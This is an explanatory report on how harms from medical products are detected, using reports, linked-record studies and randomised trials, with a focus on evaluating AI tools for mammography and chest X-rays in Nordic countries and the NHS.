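Reports can reveal failures that nobody had thought to measure. MAUDE includes reports about five people who used a home heart monitor while having a heart attack and were told that their heart rhythm was normal. The device was designed to detect certain rhythm disorders and could not detect heart attacks. At least one of the five put off going to hospital because of the result. A study of how accurately the device detects rhythm disorders would have missed this problem, because the readings may well have been correct and the danger came from how people interpreted them.

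The lost emergency alerts are a similar case. An analyst with linked records can compare deaths or late diagnoses between groups of patients, but has to choose the outcome in advance and may need years of data. A nurse who notices that an alert never arrived can report the fault the same day. The MHRA's examples of possible incidents include antivirus software that stops a medical program from working properly, a fault few people would think to look for in a study of diagnostic accuracy.

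A report is useful only if the person who receives it looks beyond how the device was meant to work. The supplier of the breast screening software did not do this when the West Midlands unit raised its concern in 2017.

Hardian Health suggests adding a button to each AI product so that users can report an error with one click. It also praises the manufacturers of a radiotherapy planning system and of the heart blood-flow software for reporting problems they found themselves. Ong and colleagues want standard terms for AI devices and a unique identifier for each product, which would let analysts find all the reports on it across countries and versions.

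These changes would produce more and better reports, but they would not supply the missing denominators. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers also send regulators an update every three months on changes to the training data, where hospitals use the tool and how it performs in different groups of patients. Hardian Health similarly advises hospitals that cannot report every error to audit their AI tools regularly and report the errors in aggregate. Both proposals would require someone to check the tool's results across many patients, including those whose care had raised no suspicion.

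## Linked-record studies of vaccines, drugs and implants

In active surveillance, researchers run planned searches of routine data for harm instead of waiting for reports. They have developed it furthest for vaccines and artificial joints. For these, they know how many people received each product and when, so they can calculate rates of harm, which they cannot do from case reports. In most of the well-known cases, though, a doctor, a patient or a journalist raised the alarm before researchers used the records to settle the question.

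### Observed against expected counts

The simplest method compares the number of events after an exposure with the number that would probably have happened anyway. Suppose 100,000 people receive a new vaccine and researchers follow each for 28 days. For each age group and sex, the researchers take the rate of a rare type of clot in earlier years and multiply it by the number of vaccinated people in that group and the length of follow-up. Adding the results gives an expected count of, say, 2. If hospital records show 9 clots, the ratio is 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5 and the excess is 7 per 100,000 people. Chance alone would produce 9 or more clots about once in 4,200 such comparisons.

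*Arterial events, venous thromboembolism, thrombocytopenia, and bleeding after vaccination with Oxford-AstraZeneca ChAdOx1-S* (Pottegård and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to 281,264 people in Denmark and Norway. All were aged 18 to 65 and had received a first dose of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine in February or March 2021. Within 28 days they had 59 clots in veins, when 30 were expected. Clots in the veins that drain the brain were 20 times as common as expected. That estimate is based on only about seven cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 8 to 42, but even an eightfold increase would be serious.

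The same study shows a weakness of the method. Only 15 of the vaccinated people died, compared with an expected 44. The expected figure came from years before the pandemic, so protection against Covid-19 cannot explain the gap. The people vaccinated first must have been healthier than the general population, so the expected counts for other outcomes may also have been too high. But doctors may have looked harder for clots and bleeding in vaccinated patients, which would have raised the observed counts.

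Several groups reported the unusual clots in late February 2021, according to *Association of COVID-19 vaccines ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 with major venous, arterial*, an English study of 46 million adults. Data from the Nordic registers later confirmed these reports and put the risk at an extra 2.5 brain-vein clots per 100,000 people vaccinated.

Even a whole country can be too small for studying very rare events. *First-dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccines and thrombocytopenic, thromboembolic and hemorrhagic events* covered 2.53 million people in Scotland who had received the AstraZeneca or Pfizer vaccine. Only six of them had a clot in a vein of the brain afterwards, too few for the researchers to draw a reliable conclusion.

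### Patients as their own comparison

England offered its first Covid-19 vaccines to care home residents, people over 80 and frontline health and care workers. Their risk of a clot differed from other people's even before vaccination, so comparing them with people still waiting could be misleading. The self-controlled case series, which the statistician Paddy Farrington introduced in 1995, avoids the problem by comparing different periods in the same person's life.

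The analyst starts with only those people who had the event. For each one, the analyst marks a risk window, such as the 28 days after vaccination, and treats the rest of the observation period as the comparison. Suppose 60 people each had a clot during the year in which they were vaccinated. If the vaccine made no difference, about 60 × 28/365 = 4.6 of the clots should fall inside the window. If 12 fell inside it and 48 in the other 337 days, then:

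rate ratio = (12 ÷ 28) / (48 ÷ 337) ≈ 3

Genes, sex and long-standing illnesses are the same in both periods, so they cannot explain the difference, even if nobody measured them. Age and season do change, so the analyst has to adjust for them. The method suits exposures whose effect wears off and events with a sudden, accurately dated start (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *Core Concepts*). Analysts may also need to leave out the days just before vaccination, because someone who has just had a clot is likely to postpone the appointment.

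*Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* used this design on the linked records of 29.1 million vaccinated people in England. It examined the 28 days after a first dose and the 28 days after a positive virus test to compare the risks of the vaccine with those of the infection. In the Scottish study, the apparent rise in arterial clots and bleeding after the AstraZeneca vaccine was smaller in the self-controlled analysis, probably because some of it had come from differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

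### Repeated looks at growing data

Regulators want to learn about a harmful vaccine while people can still avoid it, so analysts may check the data every week. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each check uses a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate, a year of weekly checks on the growing data would wrongly implicate a harmless vaccine about one time in three.

Sequential tests keep the total false-alarm rate at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Abraham Wald's original version, from 1945, required the analyst to choose in advance how large a harm to look for. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes how this choice was a problem for the team behind the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American network that links the records of several health insurers. The same data could suggest that a vaccine was harmful or safe, depending on the size the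 team chose.

A simple example shows how. Suppose analysts expect 100 seizures and see 120. To test for a relative risk of r, they calculate:

evidence of harm = seen × ln(r) − expected × (r − 1)

A positive result favours harm, and a negative one favours no increase. For a 20% increase (r = 1.2), the result is +1.9, so the data fit that increase better than no increase. For a doubling (r = 2), it is −16.8, so the data fit no increase much better than a doubling.

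Martin Kulldorff, one of the Datalink's statisticians, solved this by setting r to the ratio of observed to expected events in the data, here 120 ÷ 100. The analyst now chooses only the total false-alarm rate and the maximum length of surveillance. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold is usually between 3 and 4. The 120 seizures score 1.9, so monitoring continues. The 9 clots against an expected 2 would score 6.5 and set off the alarm.

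The Datalink has run such tests since 2005, and in one case the tests themselves detected a safety problem. Analysts were monitoring a new combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. They knew to watch for seizures because earlier studies had linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to them. They found that children who received the combined vaccine had twice as many seizures as children who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. US health officials then recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children.

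The tests can also ease safety concerns. Soon after a new meningitis vaccine came out in 2005, doctors and others reported a few cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The Datalink showed no increase in the syndrome among vaccinated people, and vaccination continued while researchers planned a larger study.

False alarms still occur, often because the comparison is unfair. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the shingles vaccine Shingrix. Early monitoring suggested a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but the increase did not last. Records also arrive late, so some Datalink studies waited 12 weeks for them to be nearly complete.

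When Davis and colleagues tried their system on old data, a new whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it had replaced, the opposite of what earlier trials had suggested. The health plans had become better at recording seizures over the years, which made the newer vaccine look worse. Once the team corrected for this trend, the new vaccine had the lower risk.

### Narcolepsy after the Pandemrix flu vaccine

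Finland introduced the swine flu vaccine Pandemrix in October 2009, during the pandemic. By December, the Finnish sleep specialist Markku Partinen suspected that it had caused narcolepsy in a child, according to *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later*. Finnish neurologists discussed the idea in February 2010, but the public did not hear of it until August, long after the vaccination campaign had ended. Narcolepsy, which causes overwhelming daytime sleepiness, was not on the European Medicines Agency's list of conditions to watch.

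*AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase...* (Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues, 2012) studied all 915,854 people in Finland born from 1991 to 2005, 75% of whom had received the vaccine. It used personal identity codes to link vaccination dates to hospital diagnoses, and two experts then checked each patient's notes. There were 46 cases of narcolepsy after vaccination and 7 in people who were unvaccinated at the time, including in the months before the campaign. The rates were 9.0 and 0.7 per 100,000 person-years, a ratio of 12.7. There was about one extra case for every 16,000 people vaccinated.

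The main analysis stopped on 15 August 2010, the day before the press began to report the link between the vaccine and narcolepsy, because publicity changes how quickly doctors recognise a disease. After that date, the average wait between referral and diagnosis fell from 122 days to 42. The flu virus could also have caused the narcolepsy, but it had infected unvaccinated children too. If unvaccinated children had developed narcolepsy at the same rate as vaccinated children, they would have had about 21 cases after the campaign began, but they had only one.

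An automatic search of hospital diagnoses would probably not have detected the excess before Partinen did. When Nohynek and colleagues used diagnosis dates and ended the follow-up on 22 February 2010, the excess was not yet clear, because many of the children were already ill but still waiting for a diagnosis.

Sweden's register also confirmed a suspicion others had raised. *Characterization of the Increase in Narcolepsy following the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic* describes a sharp rise in diagnoses there, especially among children and teenagers. The size of the rise is less certain, because the register did not cover primary care and had only recently begun to include outpatient visits to neurologists. In England, researchers went to sleep centres in 2011 to test the Finnish finding. *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England* reports a 14-fold risk in people under 19, but estimates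 only 1.9 extra cases per 100,000 doses, about a third of the Finnish figure.

### Metal-on-metal hips

Hip implants take longer to wear out than vaccine side effects take to appear, so surgeons need records that cover many years. The National Joint Registry for England and Wales, founded in 2002, records each joint replacement and links it to any later operation to repair or replace the implant, known as a revision. The registry captures more than 94% of procedures, according to *Not all cemented hips are the same*.

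A metal-on-metal hip has a metal ball and a metal socket, and wear can release particles that damage the surrounding tissue. Surgeons worldwide implanted about 1.5 million large-diameter metal-on-metal hips. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* reports that one model, DePuy's ASR, had a revision rate of 7.5% within three years in the registry. The UK benchmark at the time was 10% within ten years, or roughly 3% within three. DePuy withdrew the ASR in August 2010.

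Registries came closer to raising the first alarm here than in the vaccine cases. Australia's joint registry had flagged the ASR's high revision rate by 2008. In Britain, The Times and the Daily Mail reported in September 2008 that some metal hips failed within three years, according to *Have the media influenced the use of hip resurfacing arthroplasty?*, so the British registry was at least partly confirming a known concern. But the registry could compare models across thousands of operations, while a surgeon who sees a few failed hips can't easily tell a bad model from bad luck or poor technique.

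Surgeons cut back on metal-on-metal resurfacing, in which they cap the top of the thigh bone instead of removing it. It fell from about 7.5% of UK hip implants in 2007 to about 1% in 2012 (Pulikottil-Jacob, Connock and colleagues, 2016, *Has Metal-On-Metal Resurfacing Been a Cost-Effective Intervention for Health Care Providers?*). Researchers later returned to the registry, examined 3,340 revisions for the same tissue damage, and found that it was not limited to metal-on-metal designs (Matharu, Pandit and colleagues, 2016, *Adverse reactions to metal debris occur with all types of hip replacement*).

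### Pelvic mesh in England

Nobody built a comparable registry for pelvic mesh, a plastic implant that surgeons used to treat incontinence and prolapse in women. In 2003 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the NHS, recommended collecting data on one type of mesh for at least ten years, preferably in a national registry. This did not happen, partly because of doubts that every hospital would take part. Women who suffered chronic pain, nerve damage and other complications campaigned for years before the government ordered an inquiry in 2018.

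The Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review, chaired by Baroness Cumberlege, could not establish how many women had received mesh or how many had been harmed, because the health system did not have those figures (*First Do No Harm*, 2020). The NHS collected a great deal of information, but different organisations held it in forms that were hard to link, and nobody monitored patients' long-term outcomes.

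Researchers could have answered part of the question much earlier by using hospital records. In *Complications following vaginal mesh procedures for stress urinary incontinence*, Keltie, Elneil and colleagues (2017) used these records to follow 92,246 women in England who had a first mesh operation between 2007 and 2015. They estimated that 9.8% had a complication within five years. By the time the study came out, women were already suing manufacturers in several countries.

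The 9.8% is probably too low, because the study counted only complications that hospitals coded during an admission. A woman whose GP treated her for pain would not appear. The procedure codes also gave the type of operation but not the brand of mesh, so researchers could not have used the data to identify a bad product the way they did with the joint registry.

The Cumberlege review recommended a compulsory national database of implants. Each entry would include the patient's NHS number, the date, the surgeon, the hospital and the unique device identifier (a standard code for the exact product). Separate registries would hold more detailed outcomes, with the patient's consent. If an implant later proved faulty, the NHS could use the database to find everyone who had it.

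Hospitals began submitting data to the registry in April 2024, according to NHS England's *Medical Devices Outcomes Registry (MDOR)*. Submission is compulsory for NHS-funded operations that involve a higher-risk implant but voluntary for privately funded ones. At the launch, HSJ's *NHSE begins rollout of mandatory outcomes registry* reported that providers had until the end of the year to start sending all their data. By the end of 2025 the registry contained about 2.6 million devices, and NHS England's *Outcomes and Registries Programme* was aiming for 90% of NHS providers to take part by April 2026. More than 2 million patients a year have a procedure involving a high-risk device, so the registry must still have been missing many of them.

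The mesh registry opened in March 2025, 22 years after NICE's recommendation. The NHS paused most use of vaginal mesh in 2018, and the pause cannot end until registry data show that certain safety conditions have been met, according to NHS England's *Pelvic Organ Prolapse and Stress Urinary Incontinence Registry (POPSUI)*. In its *July 2026 exceptional surveillance of urinary incontinence and pelvic organ prolapse* (2026), NICE kept its restrictions on mesh and noted that outcome reporting still varied.

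### Whether a single payer is needed

England's single-payer system did not help during the mesh affair, because nobody had organised the data. The United States has many insurers, yet it leads in rapid vaccine monitoring. Of the 18 recent studies in the review by Gandhi and colleagues, 17 were American. By 2013 the Datalink covered about nine million people in ten health plans. A central team sends each plan the same computer program, and the plan returns only small tables, such as weekly counts of vaccinated people and seizures by age and sex.

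Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drugs and other medical products, is much larger. It covers about 138.7 million people whose records are still being updated, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*. Insurers keep their own records and run the analyses themselves. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) reports that the FDA used Sentinel to investigate 11 new safety signals in three years. One came from a published report of a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low after treatment with a beta-blocker. The agency used Sentinel to see how often this happened in children, and later added a warning to the drugs' labels.

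Sentinel has been less useful for finding unsuspected harms. Broad searches of the data produced two statistical alerts, and the agency closed both without a full evaluation. This is typical of drug safety. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 drug-safety signals from 1986 to 2019, only 2.9% of which rested on epidemiological data. In most of those cases, researchers were checking a suspicion raised elsewhere.

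The American approach is less suited to detecting slow harms, because an insurer's records of a patient usually stop when the patient changes insurer. In April 2024 Sentinel held 1.3 billion person-years of data under 371 million patient identifiers, an average of about three and a half years each. That is long enough to detect a seizure ten days after a vaccination but often too short to detect a hip implant that fails after seven years. Insurance claims also lack clinical detail, so the agency is linking some of them to electronic health records.

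NHS records can follow a patient for decades. A single payer makes this easier, but the Finnish researchers relied on a lifelong identity code, and local governments held the vaccination records. Someone also has to maintain the system. In January 2026, researchers reported unexplained pauses in updates to 38 of 82 American public health databases that officials had updated every month, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

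### Where clinical AI differs

In the successful studies, the date of exposure was known, the outcome was easy to notice and the product stayed the same. An AI tool that reads mammograms meets each of these conditions less well.

| | AstraZeneca vaccine | ASR hip | AI that reads mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Date and product recorded for each person | Date and model recorded for each operation | Patient's record may not show that AI was used |
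| Outcome | Very rare clot within 28 days | Further surgery on the same hip | Cancer that may appear years later, with or without AI |
| Product | Same vaccine throughout | Same implant for as long as it stays in | Software, cut-offs and scanners can change |

The missing exposure data is the easiest of these problems to fix, since the software could record its own use. The outcome is harder to deal with. Pottegård and colleagues could notice seven brain-vein clots because they expected fewer than one. If a screening service expects 300 interval cancers and the AI causes seven more, the increase is easily missed, because chance alone commonly moves such a count by 17 in either direction. Hip revisions are also fairly common, but unlike an interval cancer, a revision at least points to the product involved.

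Updates also make it harder to group patients for analysis. The lung nodule tool in the Royal College of Radiologists' example often gave different results after an update, so pooling data from the two versions would be like pooling data from two models of hip implant. Analysing the versions separately would leave fewer patients in each group. The self-controlled case series does not solve this problem. It also suits screening badly, because a missed cancer has no sudden onset and the effect of a late diagnosis does not wear off after 28 days.

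These methods suit some AI tools better, such as one that sorts head scans by urgency. That tool could cause harm within hours, and hospital systems usually record when each scan was taken and reported. Analysts could run a sequential test on the number of urgent scans reported late, calculating the expected number from the hospital's earlier records. They would have to check that the hospital had not begun to record delays more carefully when it bought the software, because more careful recording could make a harmless tool look dangerous, as once happened with the new whooping cough vaccine.

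## Randomised trials of AI within public health services

In a randomised trial, chance determines which patients have AI involved in their care. The groups should then be alike in every other way, including how thoroughly hospitals record their outcomes, so better record-keeping cannot make a harmless tool look dangerous. Such trials are usually expensive because researchers have to recruit each patient and follow them for years. A public health service can avoid much of this work because it already invites or refers the patients and records who later has a scan or a diagnosis. Researchers have run one such trial in Sweden and another in England, each with roughly 100,000 mammograms or X-rays, and a much larger one has just begun in the UK.

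### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, took place within Sweden's public screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists look for cancers.

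The results came out in three stages, starting with a safety check on 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in cancers found was barely small enough to be due to chance, so the researchers concluded only that detection had not fallen.

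*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the second stage, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. This drop implies that only about one mammogram in eight still went to two readers.

These figures do not show whether the AI group also had more missed cancers. A single radiologist with AI might find more small, slow-growing tumours than two radiologists would, but miss more of the fast-growing ones. The best check is the number of interval cancers. They are more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, and screening programmes use their rate to measure quality.

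### Waiting for interval cancers

Interval cancers, like that of the fictional Helen Marsh, appear only in records made after the screening visit. To count them, researchers have to wait until the next screen is due and match everyone in the trial against later diagnoses.

Swedish women are due for screening every 18 months to two years, or every year if their risk is high, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, so their follow-up had to run until about the end of 2024. The interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began. Other screening trials have similar waits. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial that uses AI to choose women for an extra scan and whose main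 outcome needs 27 months of follow-up.

Some interval cancers could not have been seen on the earlier mammogram. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* Two radiologists sorted the images into those that showed a cancer, those with slight signs and those with no visible signs. A randomised trial can compare its groups without this sorting, because tumours that nobody could have seen should be equally common in both.

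MASAI found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers against 93. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction due to AI, but the data do not establish a reduction, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed only to rule out a rise of more than 20%, which it narrowly did. An 18% rise would still mean about 300 extra interval cancers for every million women screened, though a small reduction is more likely.

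The difference in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was statistically significant:

with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

Most of this gain comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women found at screening. There were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screen. Some would have been found then, and others might never have harmed the woman. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel notes that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. The next round of screening would be a better test, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI simply found them earlier.

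### Chest X-rays in five English hospital trusts

The LungIMPACT trial tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays that GPs had requested at five NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024.

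The researchers randomised days instead of patients. The software, qXR from the Indian company Qure.ai, analysed every X-ray, and whoever wrote the report could always see its findings. On randomly chosen weekdays, it also alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so that they could report those first. The trial therefore measured the effect of changing the order in which staff reported X-rays, not the effect of using AI compared with not using it.

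| Median time from X-ray | Alerts on | Alerts off |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Neither of the main outcomes, time to a CT scan and time to a diagnosis, improved significantly. The stage of the cancers was also similar between groups. The figure of 53 days to a CT scan is misleadingly long because it includes scans that patients had much later for unrelated reasons. Among scans within two weeks of the X-ray, the median was eight days in both groups. The comparison of diagnosis times is less precise because only 558 patients had lung cancer. Its confidence interval is consistent with diagnosis times about 17% shorter or 16% longer with the alerts, or about a week either way.

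UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, quotes Nick Woznitza's explanation: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." Patients still had to wait for CT and clinic appointments and a meeting of specialists. English guidance says a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, but only 477 scans in the trial met that limit. In an earlier and much smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

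Even the 13-hour gain in reporting may be overstated. X-rays often waited more than a day for a report, so those from days with alerts could be reported ahead of those from days without them. The alerts may therefore have sped up some reports partly by delaying others.

The AI's findings differed from the radiology report in 30% of the trial's X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these cases and recommended some action in 4,994. The paper's summary gives a higher figure, 6,750, but that seems to include 1,756 cases that nobody reviewed.

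In 53 patients with lung cancer, the AI had marked the X-ray as abnormal but it was reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays were both marked by the AI and reported as abnormal. Some of the 53 may have lost a chance of earlier treatment, but the AI could have marked something other than the tumour, such as an enlarged heart. The patients were also not assigned to this group at random, and their tumours may have been harder to see.

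### What random allocation rules out

A hospital that monitored only reporting times would have seen the 13-hour gain and might have concluded that the software was helping patients. Following patients through to diagnosis would have been better, but without random allocation the result could still mislead. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish evaluation in which the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after the service introduced chest X-ray AI. The service had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through their appointments, so the evaluators could not attribute the improvement to the AI. Danish before-and-after studies of breast screening have a similar weakness.

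In LungIMPACT, a new radiologist or a broken CT scanner would have affected patients about equally on days with and without the AI. Randomisation also prevents the bias that can arise when radiologists choose when to use the AI, as they did in the German screening study. It also tends to balance causes that nobody has thought of, which an analyst cannot adjust for.

### The EDITH trial

The UK's EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 breast screening centres. Its entry in a trial registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three ways of reading mammograms, which each centre will assign at random to different clinic days:

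- Two human experts read every mammogram, as they do now.
- One expert reads the mammogram, and AI replaces the second reader.
- AI reads first. One expert then reads the mammograms with a low score and two read those with a high score. Those with a very high score always go to a further expert or panel for a decision.

The main outcomes, which the researchers will analyse first, are the numbers of cancers found and women called back. The researchers regard finding one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain, and will accept up to two extra callbacks per 1,000. They will later analyse interval cancers from three years of follow-up and cancers found at the next screen, which should help to settle the question MASAI left open about the extra cancers.

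Each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random. With five products and 30 centres, each product would run at only about six centres, so this alone would be a weak way to compare them. The researchers therefore also plan to run the different products on mammograms from the trial to see which works best with each make of machine. Another stated aim is to develop a method of post-market surveillance for a national roll-out.

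EDITH started late. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported in early 2025 that tests of five products would start that April. Recruitment began only in November 2026, at Cambridge University Hospitals, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). Even if recruitment finishes in November 2028 as planned, the last women will not complete three years of follow-up until late 2031.

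### What a finished trial leaves open

By then, the centres may want to use different software. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of a product called Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). A hospital that buys a later version has to assume it works at least as well. LungIMPACT's researchers allowed no software updates during the trial, which made the result easier to interpret but the trial less like ordinary use.

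Whether a trial's result applies to other products depends on why the tool succeeded or failed. Woznitza and colleagues argue that their result probably applies to any chest X-ray AI. The software marked the X-rays of most patients with lung cancer as abnormal, so the trial tested prioritisation on many cancers, and a slightly more accurate product would be unlikely to change the outcome. This argument is convincing for hospitals with similar waits for CT scans, but perhaps not for those with idle scanners. MASAI's result depends more on how well the AI detects cancer, so it may not apply to another company's product, or to clinics whose mammography machines produce images that the software scores differently, as happened in Switzerland. It also may not apply in Britain, where women wait three years between screens and a missed cancer has longer to grow.

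Radiologists' behaviour may change too. After several years with a reliable tool, they may look less carefully at mammograms with a low score. If the tool raises too many false alarms, they may start to ignore it. A trial that lasts 18 months can miss both changes. EDITH will record how long experts spend on their readings and how they perform with different AI products, but only until the trial ends.

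### Randomising the roll-out

One way to keep learning would be to continue randomising as a tool or an update spreads. A health service rarely installs software everywhere on the same day, so some hospitals have to wait in any case. If officials draw lots for the order, the hospitals still waiting become a fair comparison group. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design. With nine regions, it might look like this:

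| Regions | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Old version | New version | New version | New version |
| D, E, F | Old version | Old version | New version | New version |
| G, H, I | Old version | Old version | Old version | New version |

Suppose every region calls back about 4% of women in January. If the six regions with the new version call back 5.5% in March while the other three still call back 4%, the update is the likely cause. If all nine had risen to 5.5%, analysts would look for something that had changed nationally. By April every region has the new version, so current rates can no longer be compared, but women who attended in February and March remain in their randomised groups. Analysts can compare interval cancers between those groups years later, as long as the records show which version read each mammogram.

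England's breast screening programme has already run a randomised trial, AgeX, within its routine service, though a date fault in the trial's software shows the risk of doing so. The rollout of chest X-ray AI across England, due to continue until 2029, was a more recent opportunity. It would have been long enough for a large comparison if officials had randomised the order in which sites received the AI.

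Randomising is difficult in practice because trusts choose their own suppliers and are ready at different times, and a manufacturer may not want to support two versions at once. Officials could reduce the problem of differences between trusts by drawing lots only among those that are ready. For updates, a manufacturer could install the new version in a random half of its hospitals a few weeks early. This would be enough to detect a jump in callbacks, but probably not a small rise in missed cancers. An urgent repair to a dangerous fault should go to all hospitals immediately. With only nine regions to randomise, chance could also put the busiest hospitals in the same group. Randomising by clinic day avoids this because each hospital is compared with itself, but staff have to switch versions between days.

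EDITH took 19 months longer than planned to start. If every update needed a trial with a similar delay, the software would be out of date before anyone had tested it. Randomised roll-out would work only with standing arrangements for ethics approval, data and analysis, so that each new version did not need a new research project.

The main ethical objection is that patients would take part in an experiment without agreeing to it. An ethics committee allowed LungIMPACT to proceed without individual consent. Notices in radiology departments told patients how to opt out, and only one patient did. Patients may not have minded, or few may have read the notices. The researchers say they could not compare AI with no AI because patients had not consented. EDITH does make that comparison, with an ethics committee's approval, but it tells women about the study in their invitation letters and lets them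 opt out.

Randomisation also makes some patients wait for a tool that may be better. While nobody knows whether it is, drawing lots is at least as fair as letting the best-organised hospitals go first. Randomisation becomes harder to defend as evidence builds up. After MASAI, a Swedish region would find it harder to justify withholding the same software from half of its women simply to repeat the trial. With an update, however, the patients who wait still get the version that has already passed a trial, and those who go first take the greater risk. Someone therefore needs the authority to stop the roll-out and restore the old version if callbacks or missed cancers start to rise.

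## Observational studies of AI in routine Nordic and NHS care

Most health services introduce AI without random assignment, so researchers later compare patients in a region or hospital that uses it with earlier patients or with patients elsewhere. These observational studies are cheaper than trials and cover ordinary care, but the groups may differ in ways unrelated to the software.

### Breast screening around Copenhagen

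The Capital Region of Denmark began using Transpara, the AI from Sweden's MASAI trial, on 18 November 2021. The software scores every mammogram. One radiologist reads those with a low score, and two read the rest with the AI's help. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), Ilse Vejborg, who heads the programme, describes the main goal as reducing radiologists' workload without any loss of quality.

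*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (2024), by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compared women aged 50 to 69 screened in the year before the change with those screened in the 11 months after it. Every woman screened after the change had an AI score, so the researchers knew who had been exposed. They took the outcomes from records of biopsies and operations. The researchers included Vejborg and Nico Karssemeijer, who co-founded the company that makes Transpara.

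| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Called back for tests | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Cancer found | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| False positives | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Invasive cancers, as a share of those found | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Median time since last screen | 845 days | 993 days |

Radiologists also did a third less reading. All of these measures improved after the AI was introduced, but the callback rate might have fallen even without it, because it was unusually high the year before. Vejborg's slides give a rate of 2.5% for 2018 to 2020, almost the same as the rate with AI.

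The rise in detected cancers could also be due to longer waits between screens rather than to AI, because a longer wait gives tumours more time to become visible. The programme aims to screen women every two years but was running late, and the women in the AI period had waited 18% longer since their last screen. Detection also rose by 18%, although the near-exact match is probably a coincidence.

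Vejborg breaks the detection rates down by waiting time. Among women who had waited about 28 to 32 months, radiologists found cancer in 0.64% before AI and 0.96% with it, so the longer wait does not seem to explain the whole rise. But few women in the AI period had waited that short a time, and those who had may have been at higher risk, because the programme prioritised women who had already had breast cancer. Most women in the AI period had waited longer than 32 months, and their detection rate was 0.77%, compared with 0.73% for the largest group before AI, who had waited 24 to 28 months.

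About half of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some of these would never have become dangerous. The researchers followed some women for only 180 days, so they could not count most of the interval cancers.

A later study by Lauritzen and colleagues followed women for two years. It covers 270,974 women, 156,151 of them screened with AI. Radiologists found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.5 before it. Interval cancers fell from 30.3% of all known cancers to 26.7%, a difference that was only just statistically significant. If the figures all describe the same women, they also give the number of interval cancers per 1,000:

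before AI: 6.5 × 30.3 / 69.7 ≈ 2.8

with AI: 7.8 × 26.7 / 73.3 ≈ 2.8

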